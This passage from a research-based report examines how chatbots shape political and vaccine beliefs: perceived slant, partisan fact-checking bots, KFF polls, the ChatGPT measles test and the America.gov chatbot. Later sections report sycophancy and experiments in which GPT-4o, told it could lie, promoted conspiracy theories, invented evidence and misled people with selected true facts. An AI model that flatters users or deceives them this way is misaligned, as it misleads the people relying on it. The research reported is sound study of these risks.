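Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a simple remedy by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. Without the instruction, one of Alibaba's models said the US should abolish the death penalty because abolition "promotes fairness", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. People rated this answer as left-leaning. With the instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments for both positions and concluded that there was no consensus. Models given the instruction used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often.

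People saw less left slant in the neutral answers, rated them as better and trusted them more. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who had seen the most to begin with.

Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. Democrats rated left-slanted answers more highly than Republicans did, and the reverse held for right-slanted ones. The shared preference for seemingly unslanted answers counts against the idea that people mainly want a chatbot to agree with them. It is weaker evidence than the neutrality experiment, though, because liking an answer may keep people from noticing its slant.

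These studies didn't test persuasion, so they can't show whether a neutral tone makes a chatbot more persuasive. The results of the bias warnings suggest that it might, since people who suspected ChatGPT of partisanship were persuaded less. If so, a developer who wanted to mislead people would have a reason to make the chatbot sound balanced.

### Slant is not the same as error

There is no correct answer for a chatbot to give on whether to keep the death penalty, because the question depends partly on values. But whether widespread fraud decided the 2020 presidential election is a question of fact, and the accurate answer is no. Because Democrats also say this, a reader may see the answer as slanted even though it is correct. A chatbot that gives equal space to the claims of fraud and the evidence against them may seem fair to both parties but leave its readers misinformed.

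Westwood's team deliberately chose contested issues, so we can learn little from their results about how people judge accurate answers to factual questions. Hall plans to study this, and told Harrison that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might seem biased. This matters for policy because the "woke AI" order calls for models that are both truthful and neutral. A company that tuned its model until nobody complained of slant could make it neutral but less truthful. Hall gives an example from 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's tweeting of memes had done society more harm, and Gemini replied that this was up to each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer.

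Hall proposes that a model set out the main perspectives when a question depends on values or the evidence is mixed, and give a plain answer when the evidence is overwhelming. But someone still has to decide which kind of question it is, and partisans often disagree about that, as they do with COVID-19 vaccine safety.

### A left-wing and a right-wing fact-checker

A bot can also lean to one side and still give mostly accurate verdicts. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two such bots from GPT-5.1, one liberal and one conservative, to see whether people would accept corrections from the one that leaned against them. Each bot could search only news sites on its own side and was instructed to reflect that side's principles. Each had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite at least three sources, including a fact-checking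 site such as Snopes where possible.

The 705 American participants first rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5. Four headlines were true and four were false, and two of each favoured each party. Participants then had at least one exchange about each headline with a left-leaning or right-leaning bot, and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used one bot for four headlines and the other for the rest. In the second, 293 people chose a single bot for all eight. The researchers listed some of the outlets each bot used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. They didn't tell participants which way the bots leaned, but most participants worked it out.

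When people could choose between two bots, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one, which checked news against liberal outlets, and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This resembles the split between Perplexity and Grok on X, though more than a third of conservatives and three quarters of moderates preferred the left-leaning bot.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, assigned bots (1–5 scale) | Change in trust, chosen bot (1–5 scale) |
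|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the bot called a headline true or false, people's trust in the headline shifted to match, whether or not the bot was right. No group rated the headlines a second time without using a bot, but rating them again seems unlikely on its own to have raised trust in one set of true headlines and lowered it in another.

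The bot's politics made little difference. The distance between a person's views and the bot's had no detectable effect for false headlines. For true headlines, it had an effect only in the first experiment, and mainly when the headline also favoured the other side. When a headline was four steps from the participant's own position on a seven-point political scale, the estimates imply that each further step between the participant and the bot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. A conservative would therefore have been somewhat less inclined to believe good news about Democrats from a liberal bot than from a moderate one.

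The effect is small, and the causation could run the other way. Participants judged the bots' politics at the end, so some may have placed a bot further from themselves because it had vouched for a headline they disliked. The second experiment found no such pattern, but it had little chance of finding one because most people had chosen a bot they agreed with. He and colleagues also write that, in the second experiment, trust fell less for false headlines that suited the reader's side, as motivated reasoning would predict. But the estimate they report is positive, which implies the opposite, so the result can't support either explanation.

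Three things may explain why the bot's lean mattered so little here when Grok's name divided the parties. The participants had never heard of these bots and had no feelings about their owners. They could also see the sources and ask questions, so they didn't have to rely on the bot's reputation. And the lean rarely changed the verdict. The left-leaning bot judged 88% to 91% of the headlines correctly, and the right-leaning bot 80% to 91%, depending on the experiment and the type of headline. The experiments show that partisans will accept mostly accurate corrections from a bot on the other side, but not how they would respond to one that skewed its verdicts to help its party.

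### When the fact-checker is wrong

We can use the table to estimate how accurate a bot must be to do more good than harm. If every verdict were either true or false and the effects were the same size as in the first experiment, a bot would raise average trust in true headlines if it was right about slightly more than half of them. It would lower average trust in false headlines if it was right about at least 37% of them. Both of He's bots were far above these thresholds, but a wrong answer could still mislead a reader about a particular story.

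DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans 40 political headlines with fact-checks from an earlier chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5. It correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. On average, its fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 13 percentage points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points.

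ChatGPT 3.5 had no web search, so its failures are weak evidence of how well current models know the news. But search alone may not be enough. In a follow-up led by DeVerna, leading models with web search and advanced reasoning still did poorly at a harder task that required finer distinctions than true or false. They did much better with a curated collection of evidence, according to the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The instruction to consult fact-checking sites may have helped He's bots in the same way. A general chatbot that people tag on X has no such instruction unless its owner adds one.

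### Republicans and posts that support Trump

Many Republicans distrust professional fact-checkers. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. An AI might therefore be able to correct Republicans where a human organization would fail. Hegemann tested this possibility in September 2025 in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*. The experiment showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated Facebook feed of 17 posts, in which fictional users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Twelve of the statements were misleading and five were true. Posts randomly carried either no label or a label with added context from fact-checkers, other users or an unbranded AI. Participants could like, share or comment on each post.

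| Label on a misleading post | How often people engaged with it | Difference from no label (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – |
| Fact-checkers | 56.5% | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Other users | 55.4% | −2.1 |
| AI | 55.2% | −2.3 |

Hegemann had predicted that AI labels would do worst, partly because Yaqub and colleagues had found in 2020 that such labels made Republicans more willing to share false posts. Instead, the AI label reduced engagement by 1.3 points more than the fact-checkers' label did, and about as much as the label from other users. Labels did not reduce engagement with true posts, so people weren't simply avoiding anything with a label.

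The differences are real but very small. Using an AI label instead of a fact-checker's label would prevent about 13 interactions per 1,000 views of misleading posts. The AI label's advantage is also smaller than Hegemann suggests by concluding that fact-checkers had no influence on Republicans. The main analysis left out 241 people who never engaged with any post. When Hegemann included them, the fact-checkers' label reduced engagement by a statistically significant 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the AI label. Cameron Martel and Rand had earlier found that fact-checkers' warnings reduce sharing even among people who distrust fact-checkers, by more than 16% according to Glauser.

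In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than the alternatives. The experiment didn't measure this, and Republicans in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study were already warier of ChatGPT than Democrats were. Perhaps Republicans distrust AI but distrust fact-checkers even more. The label said only "AI", and one that named ChatGPT or Grok might have had a different effect. Democrats, whom Hegemann did not study, might also have responded differently to the same labels. Glauser notes that researchers know far less about how the public views AI fact-checking than about how it views human fact-checking.

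### How accurate people think the checker is

Telling people how reliable the checker is might reduce such suspicion. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, which reports two experiments with 1,372 people. Participants read a false claim that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest level in 50 years. They then read a correction from an automated fact-checker, which said that gun ownership had not changed. In the first experiment, people had widely different ideas of how accurate the checker would be, and those who favoured gun control were more likely to go on believing the claim. In the second, the researchers described the checker as 67% accurate to some people and 97% accurate to others. Prior views still shaped belief among those told 67%, but mattered less among those told 97%.

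Amaddio and colleagues describe these reactions as biased, but Bayes' rule predicts much the same pattern in people who have no preference about whether the claim is true. If one person thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true and another thinks it is 30% likely, a correction from a checker that is right 67% of the time should lower those probabilities to about 66% and 17%, leaving the two people almost as far apart as before. The same correction from a checker that is right 97% of the time should lower them to about 11% and 1%, because prior beliefs matter less when the source is more reliable.

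After the checker corrected the claim, people's views on gun control also influenced how reliable they thought it was, particularly when they had heard that it was only 67% accurate. This too can happen without motivated reasoning, as with the vaccine doubter in the earlier example.

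## What happens when people ask chatbots about vaccines in ordinary life

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the chatbot and the topic, and often told the model what to argue. In ordinary life, people decide for themselves whether to ask a chatbot about a vaccine, which one to ask, how to word the question and when to stop. Republicans and Democrats on X, for example, tend to pick different bots. If people who ask chatbots about vaccines hold different beliefs from people who don't, the difference may have existed before they asked.

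KFF, a US health policy research organization, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 about four false claims, including that the vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) have been proven to cause autism. KFF (2026) found that people who often got health information from AI or social media were more likely to think the MMR claim was "probably" or "definitely" true.

| Use for health information | AI chatbots: share who think the claim true | Social media: share who think the claim true |
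|---|---|---|
| At least weekly | 35% | 37% |
| Never | 20% | 16% |

KFF's *Poll* (2026), the accompanying news release, describes both figures for weekly users as about twice the figure for people who never use the source. For AI, the ratio is 1.75. The 15-point gap between weekly AI users and people who never use AI is unlikely to be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 7 points, judging by the margins KFF gives for groups of similar size.

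Most of the 35% are probably unsure, since fewer than one in ten adults firmly believed any of the four claims. Weekly social media users were more likely to believe all four, but KFF reports a link with AI use only for the claims about measles and mRNA vaccines, not for the claim that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus.

### Why frequent users might believe more myths

The randomized experiments give little support to the obvious explanation that chatbots mislead people. Talking with ChatGPT made the vaccine sceptics in Hornsey's study slightly less sceptical, and the chatbots in the HPV trials rarely gave inaccurate information. But the researchers set the task in these studies, and someone at home might ask questions that produce worse answers.

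Perhaps people who doubt vaccines are more likely to ask chatbots about them, since a parent who is sure that the MMR vaccine is safe has little reason to ask. KFF puts 31% of adults in a "mixed middle" who gave a mix of true and false answers on the four claims and were unsure about at least half of them. People who use AI for health at least occasionally were somewhat more likely to be in this group.

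A third possibility is that something else, such as distrust of doctors, leads people both to consult chatbots and to believe the claims. Among adults without a health provider they trust to answer their questions, 39% thought the autism claim true, compared with 24% of the rest. This gap is also 15 points, so it could explain the whole AI gap only if every weekly AI user lacked a trusted provider and every non-user had one. Only 16% of adults lack one, so it can explain only a small part of the AI gap. But having a trusted provider is a crude measure of what people think of medicine, because someone may trust their own doctor and still suspect that the profession hides the risks of vaccines.

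Social media may also account for some of the gap, because some people use both sources. Suppose belief depended only on social media, with 37% of weekly users and 16% of everyone else believing the claim. To explain the whole gap, weekly AI users would have to be about 70 percentage points more likely than non-users to use social media weekly. A difference that large is implausible, but a smaller one could still explain several points of the gap.

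KFF says the links remain after it controls for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and party, and the news release adds insurance. Neither document lists trust in doctors as a control, or says that the AI analysis controls for social media use. The listed controls probably matter more for the social media gap. An earlier analysis of the same poll (KFF, 2026) found that people who use social media for health tend to have lower incomes and less education, while AI use varies less with either. KFF doesn't publish the size of the gaps after adjustment, so we can't tell whether social media still has the stronger link.

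Trends over time are weak evidence about whether chatbots change vaccine beliefs. According to KFF's full results, the share of adults who used AI for health at least weekly rose from 13% to 20% between June 2024 and May 2026, and the share who never did fell from 63% to 41%. Belief in the autism claim has not changed notably since 2023, but the poll is too imprecise to rule out harm from chatbots. Even if weekly use made each new weekly user 15 points more likely to believe the claim, belief among all adults would have risen by only about 1 point, which is within the poll's 3-point margin of error.

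### A study that could find the cause

Researchers can't easily forbid people to use chatbots, but they can encourage some to start. They could recruit people who seldom ask AI about health, give a random half free access and regular reminders, and ask everyone about vaccines at the start and a year later. If the encouragement affects belief only by increasing use,

effect of using AI = difference in belief between the groups ÷ difference in use between the groups

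If the reminders raised weekly use by 20 percentage points and belief in the autism claim by 3, the effect of weekly use would be 3 ÷ 0.20, or 15 points, which is the whole of KFF's gap. If the gap exists only because doubters choose chatbots, or because distrust of doctors causes both chatbot use and belief in the claim, the reminders should not raise belief. The study would need about 6,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that 3-point difference.

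If belief did not rise, researchers would still want to know whether doubt or distrust came before AI use. They could survey the same people repeatedly to see whether those who later started using AI had already doubted vaccines, and whether earlier distrust of doctors explained this. Participants could also share their chat histories, which would show what they asked and what the chatbot answered.

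### How much users trust the answers

People who use AI for health questions trust it far more than people who don't. In a KFF poll published in March 2026, 32% of adults had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. Of those who had asked about physical health, 69% trusted it at least a fair amount for reliable health information, while about eight in ten non-users had little or no trust in it. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try it.

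In the May poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were also confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, compared with 51% of those who used it less or never. But frequent users were also more likely to believe the claims about measles vaccines, so confidence evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy. Some may be confident because they have never checked a chatbot's answers. KFF's *Correcting False Health Claims and Navigating AI-Generated Information* (2026) cites research suggesting people may be less likely to visit the original sources behind AI-generated answers. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites other research suggesting people may place more trust in conversational AI.

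### What ChatGPT tells a hesitant parent

By early October 2026, Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases that year, the most of any state. The Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics at the University of Pennsylvania tested how ChatGPT would answer parents' questions, such as whether the vaccine causes autism and whether healthy food protects against measles. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that the answers generally followed the evidence. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination, gave the CDC's two-dose schedule, and wrote that the best available evidence shows no link with autism.

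The testers then asked for help refusing the vaccine. When they asked what to tell a doctor to support that decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each concern. It found a Philadelphia practice that accepts unvaccinated children, but said this didn't mean the practice would sign exemptions. When the testers asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks, ChatGPT said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that other research had contradicted or journals had retracted, but it didn't list any papers.

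That last answer could backfire with a sceptic. The vaccine does have side effects, including rare seizures caused by fever, which ChatGPT mentioned elsewhere. A parent who asks for the research and gets none has some reason to suspect that the chatbot would call the vaccine safe whatever the research showed. As with the rigged adviser described earlier, that suspicion makes its other answers less convincing, including the accurate ones. ChatGPT gave a fuller answer when asked to help persuade a sceptical relative to vaccinate. It suggested five strategies, including imagining regretting each choice.

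The test was informal, and its results may not hold for other chatbots or other wordings. A more systematic audit was less reassuring, though it used much older models. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects: vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes these subjects as already prone to misinformation. Two experts judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay (2026). These percentages cover all five subjects, so they are not error rates for vaccines alone. The wellness site mindbodygreen reports that the chatbots did relatively well on vaccines and cancer, and worst on open-ended questions.

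Even a model that answers a researcher's question well may do badly with an ordinary user. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a study in which people discussed medical scenarios with chatbots. The chatbots identified the right condition 34% of the time and recommended appropriate management 44% of the time, no better than people did with a search engine. Users often left out information the chatbot needed, and slight changes in wording frequently led to very different advice. The scenarios concerned diagnosis, which requires more details from the user than a question about vaccine safety does. But the right answer to a parent's question about a vaccine may also depend on something they don't think to mention, such as an earlier allergic reaction.

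### Leading questions and sycophancy

A chatbot can give a one-sided answer without making any mistake. Asked "What are the risks of the MMR vaccine?", it may list only risks. Even if every item is true, a parent who never asks about the risks of measles could come away thinking the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease. Other questions, such as "Why did they hide the link with autism?", contain a false assumption that the chatbot has to correct.

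Chatbots may also be sycophantic, changing their conclusions to suit the user. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. In the voice experiment on feminism, for example, users found a sycophantic GPT-4o more persuasive. A United Nations scientific panel has warned that highly agreeable AI can validate a user's beliefs regardless of accuracy, according to KFF (2026). Newsday reports that the researchers who audited the five chatbots attributed some of the problematic answers to sycophancy.

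A related weakness is that chatbots sometimes accept false claims they are shown. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a January 2026 study in the *Lancet* in which the most reliable chatbot treated more than 10% of fabricated medical claims as true, and the worst accepted more than half. It also describes how researchers invented an eye condition and published papers on it, one of which stated that the entire paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the condition to users who described similar symptoms. This is gullibility more than sycophancy, since nobody had said they wanted the condition to be real. Either way, a chatbot could confirm a false claim that a parent pastes in from social media.

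In the Pennsylvania test, however, ChatGPT did not adopt the testers' view, even though they made it plain that they wanted to refuse the vaccine. Developers may have trained it with particular care on vaccines, and the evidence on MMR is unusually clear. Sycophancy may be a greater risk where the evidence is thinner, such as on whether a healthy teenager needs another COVID-19 booster. None of these studies measured sycophancy properly, which would require asking the same model the same vaccine question many times while varying only what the user claims to believe.

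By Bayes' rule, users who expect sycophancy should change their beliefs less when a chatbot agrees with them. Suppose the parent who thinks the probability that a vaccine is safe is 0.30 hints at their doubts, and the chatbot answers "unsafe". Suppose also that the chatbot echoes the user half the time and is a 90% reliable adviser the rest of the time. A parent who thinks it is always 90% reliable will lower the probability to about 0.05, while one who knows how often it echoes people should lower it only to about 0.20. Source discounting made people harder to correct in the earlier examples, but here it keeps the parent from giving too much weight to an answer that may only repeat their own doubts.

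### Which party trusts federal vaccine advice

Chatbots usually cite health agencies in their answers about vaccines, so people's trust in those agencies affects how convincing the answers are. KFF (2026) asked Americans in January 2026 how much they trusted the CDC for reliable vaccine information. TechTarget compares the results with those from September 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

| Group | Trusted the CDC on vaccines, September 2023 | Trusted the CDC on vaccines, January 2026 |
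|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 88% | 55% |
| Independents | 61% | 46% |
| Republicans | 40% | 43% |
| All adults | 63% | 47% |

The gap between the parties shrank from 48 points to 12, almost entirely because Democrats lost trust in the CDC. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, had replaced all 17 members of the agency's vaccine advisory committee. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reports. In January 2026 it announced that it was cutting the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11.

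Republicans' trust rose by only 3 points, much less than Democrats' trust fell, so party loyalty alone doesn't explain these figures. If people trusted an agency just because their own party ran it, the two changes should have been about the same size. Republicans mostly approved of the new leadership, so dislike of it doesn't explain the small rise either. In KFF's summer 2026 figures, roughly six in ten Republicans trusted Kennedy for health information. In a separate poll reported by PBS, 80% of Republicans approved of what the federal health agencies had been doing under Trump, compared with 14% of Democrats. Many Republicans may still have distrusted the agency's staff, or remembered its advice during the pandemic. Democrats may have reacted to who was in charge, or they may have trusted the CDC less because it now contradicted most medical researchers, which would be ordinary source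 discounting.

Citing the CDC therefore persuades fewer people than it once did, and its effect varies from reader to reader. Doctors are the exception, since 86% of adults, including large majorities in both parties, trust their own doctor for health information.

### A government chatbot when official advice is in dispute

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as answering only from official government sources. The same day, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country and "free us from medical tyranny". Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs. Gounder asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that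 it got some things right and others wrong.

One of America.gov's vaccine answers contradicted President Trump, who had complained in August that the US was requiring "72 jabs" for children. According to Popular Information's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, the chatbot answered that the country did not require 72 shots, that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians, and that combination vaccines mean fewer injections than diseases covered. The developers built the chatbot with help from Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok.

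Limiting a chatbot to official sources keeps out a lot of online nonsense, but it also makes the chatbot dependent on whatever the government publishes. If the CDC's website suggests that vaccines may cause autism, a chatbot that summarizes it faithfully could present that as the official answer. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Trump has publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism, though Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link by August. In the Pennsylvania test, ChatGPT, which isn't limited to official sources, cited the CDC on the number of doses but followed the wider evidence on autism.

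Official sources can also leave out relevant findings. A CDC-led study estimated that the 2025–26 COVID-19 vaccine had at least halved emergency visits and hospitalizations linked to the disease. KFF (2026) reports that the agency's acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, cancelled the study's publication in the CDC's weekly report, citing concerns about the method, and that a medical journal published it months later. A chatbot that searched only federal publications might have missed the study.

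Sometimes there is no single official answer. In March 2026 a federal judge put the new childhood vaccine schedule on hold because of how officials had made the changes, without ruling on their medical merits. By then 29 states and Washington, D.C. had announced that they would no longer fully follow it. A parent who asks whether a baby needs a hepatitis B shot could get different correct accounts of official advice depending on the month and the state. A chatbot can help by saying what each agency or group recommends and describing the evidence behind each position. If it presents one agency's view as the only official advice, it hides a disagreement the parent needs to know about.

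The government can also change what its chatbot will discuss. On its first day, America.gov answered that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election. The next day, when asked the same question, it replied that it did not comment on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that the chatbot answered some users and refused others. It answered a question about grocery prices in the morning, refused it in the afternoon and answered it again by evening. It is unclear whether officials intervened, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

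Democrats quickly shared the election answer, and had good reason to find it convincing, because few people would expect a chatbot built by the Trump administration to contradict Trump. The same logic should make people more cautious if the chatbot starts to agree with the administration on a disputed question such as vaccines and autism. Users who have seen it withdraw an inconvenient answer can't easily tell whether that agreement reflects the evidence or a change in its instructions.

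## Chatbots instructed to argue for false claims

Distrust looked like an obstacle in most of the experiments so far because the chatbots were usually arguing for something accurate, but it would be useful if it kept people from believing a misleading chatbot. Costello and colleagues studied this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, instructing LLMs to argue for or against conspiracy theories.

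### The same theories, argued both ways

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned half to a chatbot that argued against the theory (debunking) and half to one that argued for it ("bunking"). An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed in the first experiment and the ordinary version in the second. Their instructions in both experiments allowed the model to lie. In the third, they told it to argue truthfully.

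| Model | Participants | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points out of 100) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points out of 100) | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

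In the first two experiments, belief rose about as much when the chatbot argued for the theory as it fell when the chatbot argued against it. The small differences could easily be due to chance, so being right gave the chatbot no detectable advantage. Despite OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

None of the experiments had a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. This matters less than it would with committed believers, because people who start near the middle of the scale have no strong reason to drift in one direction. In *Just the Facts*, even believers' ratings barely changed after an unrelated conversation.

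One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. Few people moved that far. In the first experiment, 7% of those who heard arguments for their theory moved at least 40 points towards it, while 16% of those who heard arguments against it moved at least 40 points away. Costello and colleagues think this could mean that truth has an advantage in producing large or lasting changes. Some of the gap probably comes from the 0-to-100 scale. Belief started at 55 on average, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points, whereas only people who started below 40 could not fall that far.

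Participants showed little sign of noticing that a chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and as containing more new information. They found the two chatbots about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the debunking ones. The second experiment gave similar results, although its difference in trust was not quite significant. One sentence in the paper reports better ratings for debunking when the experiments are pooled, but this conflicts with the separate results and the paper's abstract. People had chosen theories they found partly plausible, so they may have liked the misleading chatbot better because it agreed with them.

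### Misleading people with true facts

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its misleading effect by more than 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6. Debunking remained almost as effective as before. Since one instruction removed most of the model's false claims, it evidently had enough information to avoid them.

Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't do what the researchers had asked. According to an earlier version of the paper, this happened about 15% of the time. The model often began by supporting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts, and belief in these conversations fell by about 14 points. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.6 points, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. So when the model stuck to its side and mostly told the truth, it kept around two thirds of its power to mislead. (The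 earlier version describes the effect in these conversations as 67% *smaller*, but its other figures imply that about 67% remained.)

Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot promoting the chemtrail theory could correctly write that the US Army released chemicals over American cities in the 1950s and that some states pay for aircraft to seed clouds, but leave out that the trails behind airliners are mostly ice crystals. Fact-checkers would find nothing false in the answer. The way facts are presented can also mislead. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on how LLMs distort an account while keeping to the facts, cites earlier research in which the order of arguments, the precision of numbers and the wording of equivalent descriptions changed how people interpreted information.

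Under Bayes' rule, facts selected to support a claim should count for little. Almost any popular conspiracy theory has a few suggestive facts in its favour, so a chatbot instructed to find them will succeed whether the theory is true or false, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Readers who mistake these facts for a fair sample of the evidence will think the ratio is much higher. To correct this mistake, they would need to know that the chatbot had looked only for support, which they could not learn by checking each fact separately.

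The fourth experiment compared four newer models, again with their ordinary safeguards and with permission to lie. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the conspiracy theories. The other models' safeguards were less effective, and across the four models the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Refusing to promote the theories doesn't seem to make GPT-5.2 less persuasive, because it was effective at debunking them in *Just the Facts*. But developers have to build in this refusal, and a model can only refuse to promote claims it can identify as false. Identifying false claims is harder when the news is a few days old, as Gemini's mistakes about Charlie Kirk's death showed.

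### Corrections, and what people would post

After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had deceived them, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below its original level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its original level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails was 10% sure at the end.

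False beliefs that a chatbot has just created are therefore easy to reverse, at least under unusually favorable conditions like these. The correcting chatbot had the whole transcript, and only minutes had passed. Participants had to show they understood that some earlier claims were false, and they could tell which answer the researchers now expected. Someone misled at home might never get a correction, or might get one weeks later, when they may have forgotten where the belief came from.

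The misleading conversations also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, whereas debunking greatly improved them. One reason may be that belief after a misleading conversation averaged just under 70 out of 100 in the first experiment, and someone who is only fairly sure may prefer to post nothing. People may also want to protect their reputations, since research by Altay and colleagues suggests that sharing false news damages them. A false belief should spread more slowly if people don't post about it, but they can still act on it, for example when they vote or decide whether to vaccinate a child.

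### Distrust weakens true and false arguments alike

People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. Neither party nor ideology predicted how far people moved. An earlier version of the paper, based on the first three experiments, found no consistent role for trust, so the link may be weak. Source discounting still predicts such a link, because a person who gives less weight to everything a chatbot writes will be harder to mislead and also harder to correct.

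Whether such a person ends up better informed depends on how often chatbots mislead people. Suppose distrust weakens every argument by 28%, which is what the strong partisan warning did to DiGiuseppe and Robison's accurate ones. Using the figures for ordinary GPT-4o, debunking would then move people 9.3 points instead of 12.9, and promoting a theory would move them 8.6 points instead of 11.9. If one conversation in ten promotes a false theory and the other nine debunk one, trusting people move an average of 10.4 points towards the truth and distrustful people only 7.5. Distrust comes out ahead only when more than about half of the conversations are misleading. (This treats a point of false belief as no worse than a point of missed correction, which may be wrong where the false belief is dangerous.)

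In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can direct their distrust at the chatbots that deserve it. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In some groups the adviser was an LLM that always argued for the right answer, and in others it was an LLM that always argued for the wrong one.

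| What participants learned after each conversation | Followed the adviser that had always been right | Followed the adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants did not learn to distrust the bad adviser, even though they had been told to think critically because it might not always be correct. Feedback helped a great deal, but its effect depended on how confident people were initially. In the first experiment, the last question was one on which each participant had little confidence, and 61% still adopted the adviser's answer even though it had just been wrong four times in a row.

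Students who noticed the errors couldn't tell why the LLM made them. On seven-point scales, they rated the consistently wrong LLM about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7) as to have followed instructions to mislead them (5.9), although only the latter was true. The difference matters because a chatbot that makes honest mistakes may be reliable on other subjects, whereas one set up to mislead may be accurate except on the subject its owner cares about.

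Jones and colleagues found an advantage for the truth only when participants were already very confident of their answer. This may help explain why accuracy made no difference in the conspiracy experiments, where all participants were unsure by design. Someone who knows a subject well can recognize a bad argument without judging the speaker. But people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know. Results from physics trivia may also be a poor guide to politics, where people can be very confident and wrong.

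General suspicion of official accounts doesn't seem to protect people from being misled by a chatbot either. In the earlier analysis of the conspiracy experiments, people who tended to believe conspiracy theories were harder to talk out of them, relative to how easily the chatbot could mislead them. They may have distrusted governments and experts but not a chatbot that attacked both.

### Getting people to talk to a political chatbot

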